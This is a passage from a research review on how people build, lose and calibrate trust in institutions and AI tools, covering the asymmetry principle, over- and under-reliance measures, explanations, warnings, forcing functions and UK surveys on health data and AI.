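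The best-known claim about marginal trust is the "asymmetry principle" that Slovic (1993) proposed in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*: trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his study of college students, bad events concerning nuclear energy affected reported trust much more than good events did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two further surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, that people's initial trust in the industry mattered, as well as whether the news was good or bad.

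These results come from questionnaires, and good and bad events are hard to match for size. A radiation leak, for example, is a bigger event than a year without one. Even so, the drone experiment found a similar asymmetry when people watched a machine succeed and fail, and Guo and Yang cite a few earlier automation studies with the same result.

Slovic attributed the asymmetry to negative psychological tendencies, which later researchers called "negativity bias", according to *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013). But some asymmetry would occur without any bias. After 18 successes and 2 failures, with w = 1, one more success raises the radiologist's trust from 0.864 to 0.870, while one more failure lowers it to 0.826. The failure has about six times as much effect because high trust has further to fall than to rise. Rempel makes the same point about couples.

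By this reasoning, good news should have more effect than bad news on people whose trust is low. In a 2002 British survey, general trust in the government's handling of genetically modified food was below the midpoint of the scale, yet Poortinga and Pidgeon found that bad events had more effect than good ones. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different questions, but it suggests that trust's lack of room to rise is not the whole explanation.

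Bad events can also be better evidence than good ones. Suppose an honest company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selling patients' records in any given year, and a dishonest company has a 1 in 5 chance. A year without a sale is only 1.25 times as likely if the company is honest, so the patient learns very little from it. A sale is 200 times as likely if the company is dishonest, so it would take 24 years without a sale to outweigh one year with a sale.

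The right weight for a bad experience depends on what the patient is trusting someone to do. If she wants to know how often the tool finds tumours, a miss should count the same as a hit. If she wants to know whether the company is honest, one lie should count for much more than one true statement, because dishonest companies also tell the truth most of the time. Slovic's asymmetry therefore doesn't by itself show that the public is irrational.

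### Betrayals that good deeds do not offset

Some acts seem to be beyond any such calculation. Rempel writes that infidelity, violence or a callously broken confidence can destroy even the highest trust at once, and that a single good act rarely builds trust so dramatically. He cites no experiment, and researchers could hardly run one, but most people will know of examples.

The formula can produce such a collapse if w is large enough. A wife who has had 18 good experiences with her husband and no bad ones trusts him at 0.95. For one affair to reduce her trust to 0.10, w must be 170. But then 152 more ordinary good experiences, such as his phoning when he is late, would bring her trust back up to 0.5. Such experiences seem unlikely to make up for an affair.

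A better explanation is that betrayal changes what the earlier experiences meant. Rempel notes that as doubts grow, people reinterpret past events as support for them. When the wife learns of the affair, she may realise that her husband phoned on those evenings to stop her from wondering where he was. If her 18 good experiences become bad ones and the affair adds another, her trust falls to 1/21, or 0.05, even with w = 1. Similarly, a patient may count each year without a reported data breach in a company's favour. If she then learns that the company has been hiding breaches, she may stop counting those years in its favour, or even count them against it.

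This also helps explain why good behaviour alone may not repair the damage. The wife now knows that her husband can behave well while deceiving her, so more good behaviour is weak evidence. Connery Knox and Rempel asked people how they had rebuilt trust after a betrayal. Actions that showed commitment to the relationship predicted rebuilt trust better than apologies or extreme consistency did. The study relied on memory, so it can't establish what caused trust to recover. But if trust depended only on a count of good and bad acts, extreme consistency should have been among the best ways to restore it.

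### Are trust and distrust separate?

The formula reduces two counts to one number, which loses information. A patient who has never heard of the company (a = b = 1) has a trust score of 0.5, and so does a patient who knows of 50 good things it has done and 50 bad ones. One more good report would raise the first patient's score to 0.67 but leave the second's at about 0.5. To predict how people will react to news, we therefore need to know how much evidence they already have as well as their trust score.

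Some researchers argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can have a lot of both. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that both help people cope with uncertainty. In his view, trust lets people disregard bad outcomes and take a risk, while distrust makes them focus on bad outcomes and protect themselves. He also thought that distrust involves stronger emotions.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with the questionnaire researchers most often use to measure trust in AI. It has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust. Its creators, Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly. In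 the bad versions, the car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot made errors such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5000.

Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, whereas exact opposites would have a correlation of −1. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, these two figures would be the same size.

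This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The two-scale model failed one of the standard tests of fit that Scharowski and colleagues applied. Also, all the distrust statements are worded negatively, and people may answer negative statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023), a position paper about AI systems that explain their decisions, asks whether the second scale is an artefact of the wording. It cites David Schoorman and colleagues, who argue that researchers claiming to study distrust have only measured trust with the questions reversed.

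The correlation also combines answers about good and bad systems. Most people trust a good system and distrust a bad one, so combining the answers would produce a strong negative correlation even if some people both trusted and distrusted the same system. The study therefore does not show how often people do both.

In many cases where people seem to both trust and distrust something, they probably trust it for one purpose and distrust it for another. A patient may trust a hospital to operate on her, for example, but distrust it with her records. If so, one scale from distrust to trust may be enough for each purpose.

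Researchers still have a good practical reason to report the trust and distrust scores separately. Suppose one person gives every statement in the questionnaire 6 out of 7, whether it expresses trust or distrust, and another gives every statement 4. If researchers reverse the distrust answers and average everything, as many do, the two people get almost the same score (4.3 and 4.0), although the first has strong feelings both ways and the second has no strong feelings.

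### Critical trust

People's attitudes to public institutions are often mixed in this way. Critical trust means relying on an institution in practice while being sceptical about it. A patient with critical trust gives the hospital her records because she needs treatment, but reads the privacy notice and expects somebody to check that the hospital keeps to it. Emily Rempel and colleagues borrowed the term from Walls and colleagues (2004). Three of the researchers who developed the idea later wrote *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls, 2007).

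Trust without this critical element can have very little basis. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) describes research on the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. People trusted it highly because they saw it as independent of vested interests, but they understood little about its main functions. They may have been right about its independence, but few could have judged how well it did its job.

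The main statistical evidence for critical trust comes from Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (2003). They asked people in Britain about the government's regulation of five risks and found that the answers formed two groups. The first, general trust, covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The second, scepticism, concerned how the government makes and carries out its policies, for example whether it distorts facts in its own favour or listens too much to industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon treat the two as independent, so people can be high or low on either. They suggest that society may often work better with "critical but involved citizens" than with citizens who trust completely.

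Taylor-Gooby reports in *Social Divisions of Trust* that in the 2002 survey of 1,536 people, average general trust was below the midpoint of the scale for all five risks, and scepticism was relatively high. This combination is closer to plain distrust than to critical trust.

Poortinga and Pidgeon were surprised to find that people also viewed the government in much the same way on radioactive waste, climate change, genetic testing, mobile phones and genetically modified food. The government may have deserved about the same trust on all five. If it didn't, the answers look more like a general opinion of the government than trust calibrated to each task. People can be equally sceptical about everything, so critical trust is not necessarily calibrated.

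Taylor-Gooby found that scepticism also means different things to different people. In a 2003 survey about genetically modified food, more sceptical people trusted the government less if they were middle-class or had degrees, but slightly more if they were working-class or had less education.

His explanation is that better-off people feel able to challenge the government and want answers before they trust it, while others have doubts but feel they have no choice but to trust it. When researchers asked people about the regulation of science, the most common reasons they gave were similar to "we have to trust the scientists". If he is right, some of what these surveys record as trust is closer to resignation. But the pattern could also come from how people answer surveys. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, and if they were more common among those with less education,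 their answers would make trust and scepticism appear to rise together.

### Which parts of the accumulation view survive

The accumulation view works best for machines whose successes and failures are easy to see, which is also where it is easiest to test. Most people in the drone experiment changed their trust roughly as the formula predicts, and the formula can account for the greater effect of failures with a suitable value of w. The view is also right that trust comes in degrees, and that two people who see the same evidence can reasonably end up with different levels of trust because they started with different information.

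The formula is less accurate about people and institutions, because there the considerations are not separate items with fixed values. A wife's existing trust affects whether she counts an incident as good or bad, and one discovery can change the value of everything she has already counted. People do weigh good against bad, but they continually revise what each consideration is worth. The formula also needs a second number, for the amount of evidence, to distinguish a patient who knows nothing from one who has good reasons both to trust and to distrust. Adding that number is a smaller change than treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes, and the evidence so far does not require the larger change.

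The formula is more useful for judging how much someone should trust a technology than for describing how much they do. If someone's trust differs from what the record supports, the formula suggests possible reasons: a strong but unsupported prior belief, too much weight on failures, old results that no longer apply, or a habit of explaining failures away.

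## How can one tell whether a user's trust is calibrated, and what improves it?

To judge whether a radiologist trusts the cancer tool too much, a researcher has to measure both her trust and the tool's performance. Comparing the two scan by scan also helps, because she may trust the tool the right amount on average but trust it on the wrong scans.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three aspects of how well a person's trust fits a system's abilities. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments.

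Suppose a radiologist uses three tools, which read 60%, 80% and 95% of scans correctly, and she expects them to be right on 76%, 78% and 81%. Her average expectation matches their average accuracy, just over 78%. But her resolution is poor, because her trust varies much less than the tools' accuracy does. She will probably rely too much on the worst tool and too little on the best.

Specificity matters when one tool does several jobs. If the tool finds tumours well but measures them badly, a radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity will accept the tumours it finds but redo its measurements. High temporal specificity means that her trust also follows changes in the tool's performance over time. It drops on the morning a new scanner causes the tool to make more errors, even though the tool's long-term record still looks good.

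A user needs more evidence to judge how far to trust each of a tool's functions than to judge the tool as a whole. If the tool has read 80% of 200 scans correctly, its true success rate is probably within about 6 percentage points of 80%. But if those scans were of ten kinds, the radiologist has seen only about 20 of each, and an 80% success rate on 20 scans could be off by 18 points. Until she has seen more, she may be right to let her trust in one function affect her trust in another.

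### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can't observe trust directly, but they can record which outputs people accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Each can be expressed as a rate:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

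Suppose the cancer tool is right on 80 of 100 scans, and two radiologists, Asha and Ben, each accept its verdict on 80 of the 100.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Correct final verdicts (of 100) | 68 | 92 |

The last row assumes that the only possible verdicts are "tumour" and "no tumour", so rejecting a wrong verdict produces the right one. Asha accepts 80% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, so her choices are no better than random. She would do better to accept every output, which would give her 80 correct verdicts. Ben can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and does better than the tool alone.

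The measures used in some studies would not show this difference. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes the reliance rate, which is the share of all decisions in which the user agreed with the system. Asha and Ben both have a reliance rate of 80%, the same as the tool's accuracy. A better measure is the percentage of right outputs a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong outputs they accept. This gap is 0 percentage points for Asha and 75 for Ben.

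Over-reliance and under-reliance rates aren't enough to determine how much someone should rely on a system, because they leave out how often the system is wrong. If a tool is right on 99 scans out of 100, a radiologist who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% but makes only one mistake. A colleague who catches half the wrong outputs but also rejects 3% of the right ones makes about 3.5 mistakes per 100 scans. His checking is worthwhile only if the mistakes he prevents, such as missed tumours, are much worse than the ones he adds.

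Agreeing with a system is also different from relying on it, since the radiologist might have reached the same verdict alone. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore used a sequential procedure, in which people decide in more than one step. If a radiologist gives her own verdict, sees the tool's and then gives a final one, the researcher can see whether the tool changed her mind. But committing to an answer first may make people more careful, in which case these experiments underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the tool's verdict appears straight away.

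### What questionnaires capture and miss

Questionnaires are still the usual way to measure trust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. They also cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of an established questionnaire, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers then test whether the altered version still measures the same thing.

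Questionnaires can capture what behaviour does not reveal, such as whether someone who must use a system distrusts it. They can also record what people expect of a system before using it, and why. The Human-Computer Trust Scale, for instance, has nine statements covering a system's competence, its benevolence, the risks of using it, and the legal and other protections around it.

But a trust score alone doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to make scores on this scale easier to interpret. They showed 711 people a short video about police use of facial recognition and showed 227 people one about paying by face. Everyone then completed the questionnaire and picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". Beltrão and colleagues merged these into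 four categories and worked out which scores matched each. They regard moderate to high trust as healthy, complete trust as possible overtrust and very low trust as undertrust.

Such cut-offs can't be right for every system, since very low trust is appropriate if a police force's facial recognition often picks out the wrong person. Worrying about complete trust is more justified, because nobody can have good grounds for it after watching a video of less than four minutes, even if the system turns out to be excellent. Beltrão and colleagues themselves say that researchers should interpret the scores in context.

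A trust score of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people how likely the system is to be right on each case, then checking these probabilities against the results, as with forecasts of rain. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice and found that none had carried out a formal analysis of this kind.

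Such an analysis would also separate calibration from resolution. Suppose that for every one of 100 scans, Asha gives an 80% chance that the tool is right, while Ben gives 95% for the scans where he accepts its verdict and 20% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, since the tool is right on 80 of the 100 scans, including 76 of the 80 that Ben accepts and 4 of the 20 that he rejects. The Brier score, which forecasters use, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the tool was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Asha scores 0.16 and Ben scores 0.07, and the whole difference comes from Ben's better resolution.

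Measures of behaviour can have the same weakness as questionnaires. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered questions about their trust in an AI system and then played a single-round game with it for money. They received 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the points they sent, and the AI decided how many to return. The study used the number of points sent as its measure of trust. But the researchers had told participants that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, and with only one round, the AI had no obvious reason to return any. Sending all 100 points therefore showed a lot of trust, but quite possibly more than was justified.

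### Why reported trust and behaviour diverge

Trust is only one influence on whether people use an automatic system. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

People can also rely more on a source they trust less because it is more convenient. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI, but they relied on AI more. They rated experts higher as sources of knowledge and AI higher on social grounds, roughly meaning it was easier to approach. If that is why they relied on AI more, persuading them to trust their teachers more would not make them ask their teachers more questions.

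Trust and reliance can also change by different amounts after a mistake. Fike and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people saw an AI adviser make errors, and their reported trust in it fell more than their reliance on it. People may have been slow to act on what they had learned. But it could also be reasonable for people to keep following an adviser that makes mistakes, if they would make more mistakes without it. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare people's reliance with the quality of the adviser's remaining advice.

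The strength of the link between trust and reliance is uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which 208 people checked factual claims with help from AI, reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust in the system and how often they followed its advice. If that figure is right, trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in reliance. But the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of the sample's three groups. These figures are probably not all correct, because the groups were too similar for three negative correlations to become positive when combined. The minus signs may be misprints.

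In the same experiment, people who trusted the system more made less use of the evidence behind its verdicts (a correlation of −0.29). Muir and Moray's plant operators also checked less when they trusted more.

### Explanations, sources and stated confidence

Designers have tried many ways of helping people to rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, with mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the interventions improved reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so these results may not apply to experts such as radiologists.

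Explanations are the most obvious way to improve calibration, since a bad explanation should expose a bad answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

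The participants in *Show me the evidence* each judged eight claims. The AI system gave a verdict and a certainty percentage for each claim, and participants could open two documents containing the evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and a third saw neither. Here, too, half of the verdicts were wrong.

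| Study and condition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
| *Show me the evidence*: no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | +37.3 |
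| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | +36.6 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | +39.3 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong, and more confident even in wrong answers. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, so they seem to have treated an explanation as a sign of quality. Explanations narrowed the negative gap a little, but they mainly raised trust whether or not the answers were right.

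Sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by about 6. Taken alone, the rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Participants clicked on a source for only about 28% of the answers that had them, which limits how much the sources could help. Forty-five participants wrote that they had changed their answer after finding that a source contradicted Theta.

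Even with sources, people ended up with the right answer only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This is partly because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. That also explains why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only its answer.

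The much larger gaps in *Show me the evidence* probably have several causes. The evidence was on the same page as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But the claims also differed, and participants who doubted a verdict did not have to choose the opposite one. The comparison within that experiment is more reliable. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed which verdicts people accepted, perhaps because the evidence already gave them a way to check.

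Ease of checking would also explain an earlier result reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can quickly check an explanation that marks a suspicious spot on the scan. If the explanation instead describes statistical features of the whole image, she has nothing to look at and can only take it on trust.

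People can also easily check for contradictions. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. This protection will weaken if systems become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

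People rely more on a system's verdicts when the stated confidence is higher. In *Show me the evidence*, people followed 62.6% of verdicts given with more than 50% certainty and 46.5% of those given with less. This helps only if the verdicts with higher stated confidence are right more often. If a tool gave Asha an accurate probability for each scan, she could do as well as Ben without improving her own judgement, by rejecting the verdicts with low probabilities.

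Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not express their confidence so accurately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Having a model express uncertainty could help, but Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of doing so have worked in experiments. In *Show me the evidence*, some people found explanations of uncertainty confusing.

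### Warnings that lower all trust

A warning can reduce over-reliance without helping anyone to recognise a wrong output. Suppose Asha sees a notice that the tool makes mistakes and becomes half as likely to accept any verdict. She now accepts 32 right outputs and 8 wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen from 80% to 40%, but her under-reliance has risen from 20% to 60%, her gap is still zero, and she reaches only 44 correct verdicts instead of 68. The warning would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance.

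*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures, with advice from a language model. The researchers tried three interventions: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, the ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

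A general warning could still be worthwhile if people had been trusting a system far too much and wrongly accepting its output did much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. A warning corrects the overall level of trust, but it doesn't fix poor resolution, which is difficulty telling reliable output from unreliable output. Highlighting the parts the model is uncertain about looks more promising in principle because it shows people which parts to doubt, but it depends on the model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong.

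### Forced checking

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, automatic decisions and make people think before they accept an output. For example, an interface can hide the AI's recommendation until the user has made a judgement. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and doctors consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

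In a 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the study also found that people often disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital that lets its radiologists choose their software might therefore end up with the version that protects patients least.

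Forcing people to stop and think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps stopping to think does little to help people who have no way of working out the answer. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which showing people only part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the whole solution reduced it more, presumably because it gave them more to check.

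A required check can also become a formality. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers review the scientific literature. It drafts search terms, summarises papers and writes a report, but stops at three points until the user approves its work. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking.

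Twenty-two of them (35%) answered 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues interpret as willingness to accept the output unchecked. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 answered 1 or 2. People who identified as researchers gave the high ratings less often than the others (30% compared with 43.5%), but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

These answers are weaker evidence than a record of what people did. Nobody completed a full review, and some of the 22 might have checked the summaries carefully if their own names were going on the paper. Islam and colleagues also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the ratings can't be compared with how much trust the tool deserved. But 15 minutes is not long enough to learn whether a tool misreports papers, so high trust at that point must rest mostly on other things, perhaps including how pleasant the tool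 is to use. Islam and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-organised output makes people feel less need to check it.

Islam and colleagues propose making checks more demanding where an undetected error would do the most harm. Before approving the final report, for example, a user might have to open a cited paper and confirm that it supports a particular claim. This would at least ensure that the user looked at the evidence, which clicking "approve" does not. They have not yet tested the proposal.

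### Training

Training might improve people's judgement in a way that carries over to other tools. Haritz and colleagues argue that schools should make calibrated trust an explicit teaching aim, because they think people who don't know how a system works will use superficial cues to decide when to rely on it. In their scheme, pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then write them as a program. They would learn where such a system's errors come from by producing some themselves.

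Haritz and colleagues do not report a trial of whether pupils taught this way rely on AI more appropriately. Most current teaching is much shallower. They cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, in which nearly 60% of the entries for one major type of learning involved only pressing buttons or using a finished model.

A trial would need to measure more than trust. Haritz and colleagues cite evidence that people who know more about AI tend to have less trust in systems whose workings they cannot see. That drop in trust would be an improvement if people had trusted those systems too much, but it could also be the same general lowering of trust that a warning produces.

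Suspicious users may miss more of a system's failures than trusting users do, so teachers should not assume that the most suspicious users are the most careful. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the less complacent detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they say this needs more research.

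### Why general-purpose AI is harder

A radiologist can learn what to expect from a tool that does one job. A chatbot may summarise reports, do calculations, translate letters and answer legal questions, and be excellent at some of these tasks and poor at others. Its fluent writing gives little indication of which tasks it does well. Trust in a chatbot therefore needs much more functional specificity, but the user has less experience of each task to base that trust on.

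Developers could help by publishing evidence for each task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme for doing this. An expert scores a system for a particular task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). The system must meet all of a level's requirements to reach it. Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, using GPT-4, for answering nuclear science questions, and PhaseNet, a program that detects earthquake waves, for analysing Italian data.

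| Dimension | ChatGPT, nuclear science | PhaseNet, Italian earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance score reflects how much people know about a system's performance, not how good the performance is. ChatGPT did well on general science tests, but it reached only level 2 because Steinmetz and colleagues had no systematic results for nuclear science. A nuclear analyst therefore has to guess how far the general results apply to his questions. PhaseNet reached level 3 because researchers had tested it on the relevant data. They could tell a seismologist that it detects about 80% of the waves it should, give or take 5 percentage points, and she can calibrate her trust to that figure.

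The scheme makes trust as specific as it needs to be, but Steinmetz and colleagues have not shown that people who see the scores rely on systems more appropriately. They acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. Including usability is also questionable because, although good usability can prevent mistakes, it can also make people less inclined to check, if Islam and colleagues are right. A user who added up the five scores might trust ChatGPT more because of its attractive interface.

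The scores also go out of date. The ChatGPT scores are for GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and each new model would need a new assessment for every task. What users have learned from experience goes out of date too. Islam and colleagues cite 2019 research by Gagan Bansal and others, who found that an update that makes an AI system more accurate doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions if it conflicts with what users have come to expect.

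Suppose a chatbot gets 48 of 50 summaries right but only 32 of 50 calculations. Its user has learned to accept the summaries and redo every calculation herself, so she ends up with 98 correct results out of 100. A new version gets 45 calculations right but only 42 summaries. The chatbot's total has risen from 80 to 87, but if the user carries on as before, her total falls from 98 to 92. Her trust was well calibrated to the old version, but she sees no sign that the new one makes more errors in the summaries, which she doesn't check.

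*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends telling users about changes to a model so they can adjust their expectations. The notice would have to be specific to help this user. A notice that mentioned only the new version's higher overall accuracy would be true, but it would encourage her to trust the summaries more just as they had become less reliable.

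## On what conditions do people accept data-driven systems and AI?

A radiologist can learn from experience how far to trust the cancer tool. Most of the patients whose records were used to build it will never see its results, so their attitudes must rest on something other than experience. Researchers study these attitudes with surveys and focus groups, which usually ask whether people would be "comfortable" or "happy" with a use of data, or think it "beneficial". The answers are better evidence of acceptance than of trust.

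About half the British public say their comfort with the use of their health data depends on the situation. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,279 people aged 16 and over by an organisation that studies attitudes to health data. Forty per cent were comfortable with the use of their data, 49% said it depended on the situation, and 11% were not comfortable. Understanding Patient Data adds the first two figures together and reports that 89% are comfortable. It could equally have added the last two and reported that 60% are not unconditionally comfortable.

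### Who holds the data

Goodman, Costa and Milne (2025) surveyed 1,192 people online in July 2022 for *Trust and Perceived Trustworthiness in Health-Related Data Sharing Among UK Adults*. They asked whether people could generally trust their family, the National Health Service (NHS) and health technology companies with their health data. About 80% answered "usually" or "almost always" for family, 77% for the NHS and 45% for the companies. Only 39% gave either answer about people in general.

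Participants also picked their three most important reasons for trusting each, from a list of eight. They most often chose familiarity for family, responsible behaviour for the NHS, and responsible behaviour and openness for technology companies. Goodman and colleagues conclude that what makes someone seem trustworthy depends on the relationship. But even people who did not trust technology companies at all had to pick reasons, so the answers may partly describe what people find lacking in these companies rather than why they trust them.

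Other British surveys produce a similar ranking. In 2024 the government asked 4,947 people whether they trusted various organisations to use their data to benefit society. The NHS scored 72%, universities 64%, drug companies 62%, the government 46%, big technology companies 42% and social media companies 30%. These figures appear in Data into Action's *Public and Patient Perspectives on Non-Traditional Health Data Uses* (2025), a report by Emily Rempel for a health data programme in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Rempel also led the 2018 paper on government data science.

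Trust in the NHS does not automatically extend to its partners. In the May 2026 poll, 35% supported the NHS working with technology companies on patient data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, found that 83% of UK adults were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI.

### What the system is for

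The two institutes surveyed 3,513 UK adults in October and November 2024. They asked about eight uses of AI separately to avoid treating it as a single thing. For each use, people said whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it would be and how much it concerned them. The net score below is the average benefit rating minus the average concern rating, so a negative score means concern was greater.

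| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 40% | 86% | 1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 1.17 |
| General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 0.38 |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | −0.07 |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | −0.56 |

People's opinions differ greatly between two medical uses of AI, cancer scans and mental health chatbots. Eighty-five per cent thought AI could detect cancer earlier, while 68% worried that mental health chatbots would replace human contact and 63% that users might not realise they were talking to a machine. These reasons suggest that most people regard reading a scan as a technical task and therapy as a relationship.

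The risk involved also matters. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the UK public between July and October 2025. Sixty-six per cent supported AI for administrative work such as sending letters and planning staff rotas, compared with 54% for patient care such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. The 54% can be reconciled with the 86% who thought AI beneficial for cancer scans, because people can think something beneficial without supporting it, and the Health Foundation's question covered treatment as well as diagnosis.

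How researchers ask about a use of AI can change how popular it appears. In an earlier wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of applications. Their choices generally depended more on the application than on the risks and benefits attached to it, and they were averse to AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people to rate loan assessment on its own and found that its perceived benefits slightly outweighed concern. Perhaps people object to AI loan assessment only when they compare it with uses such as detecting cancer.

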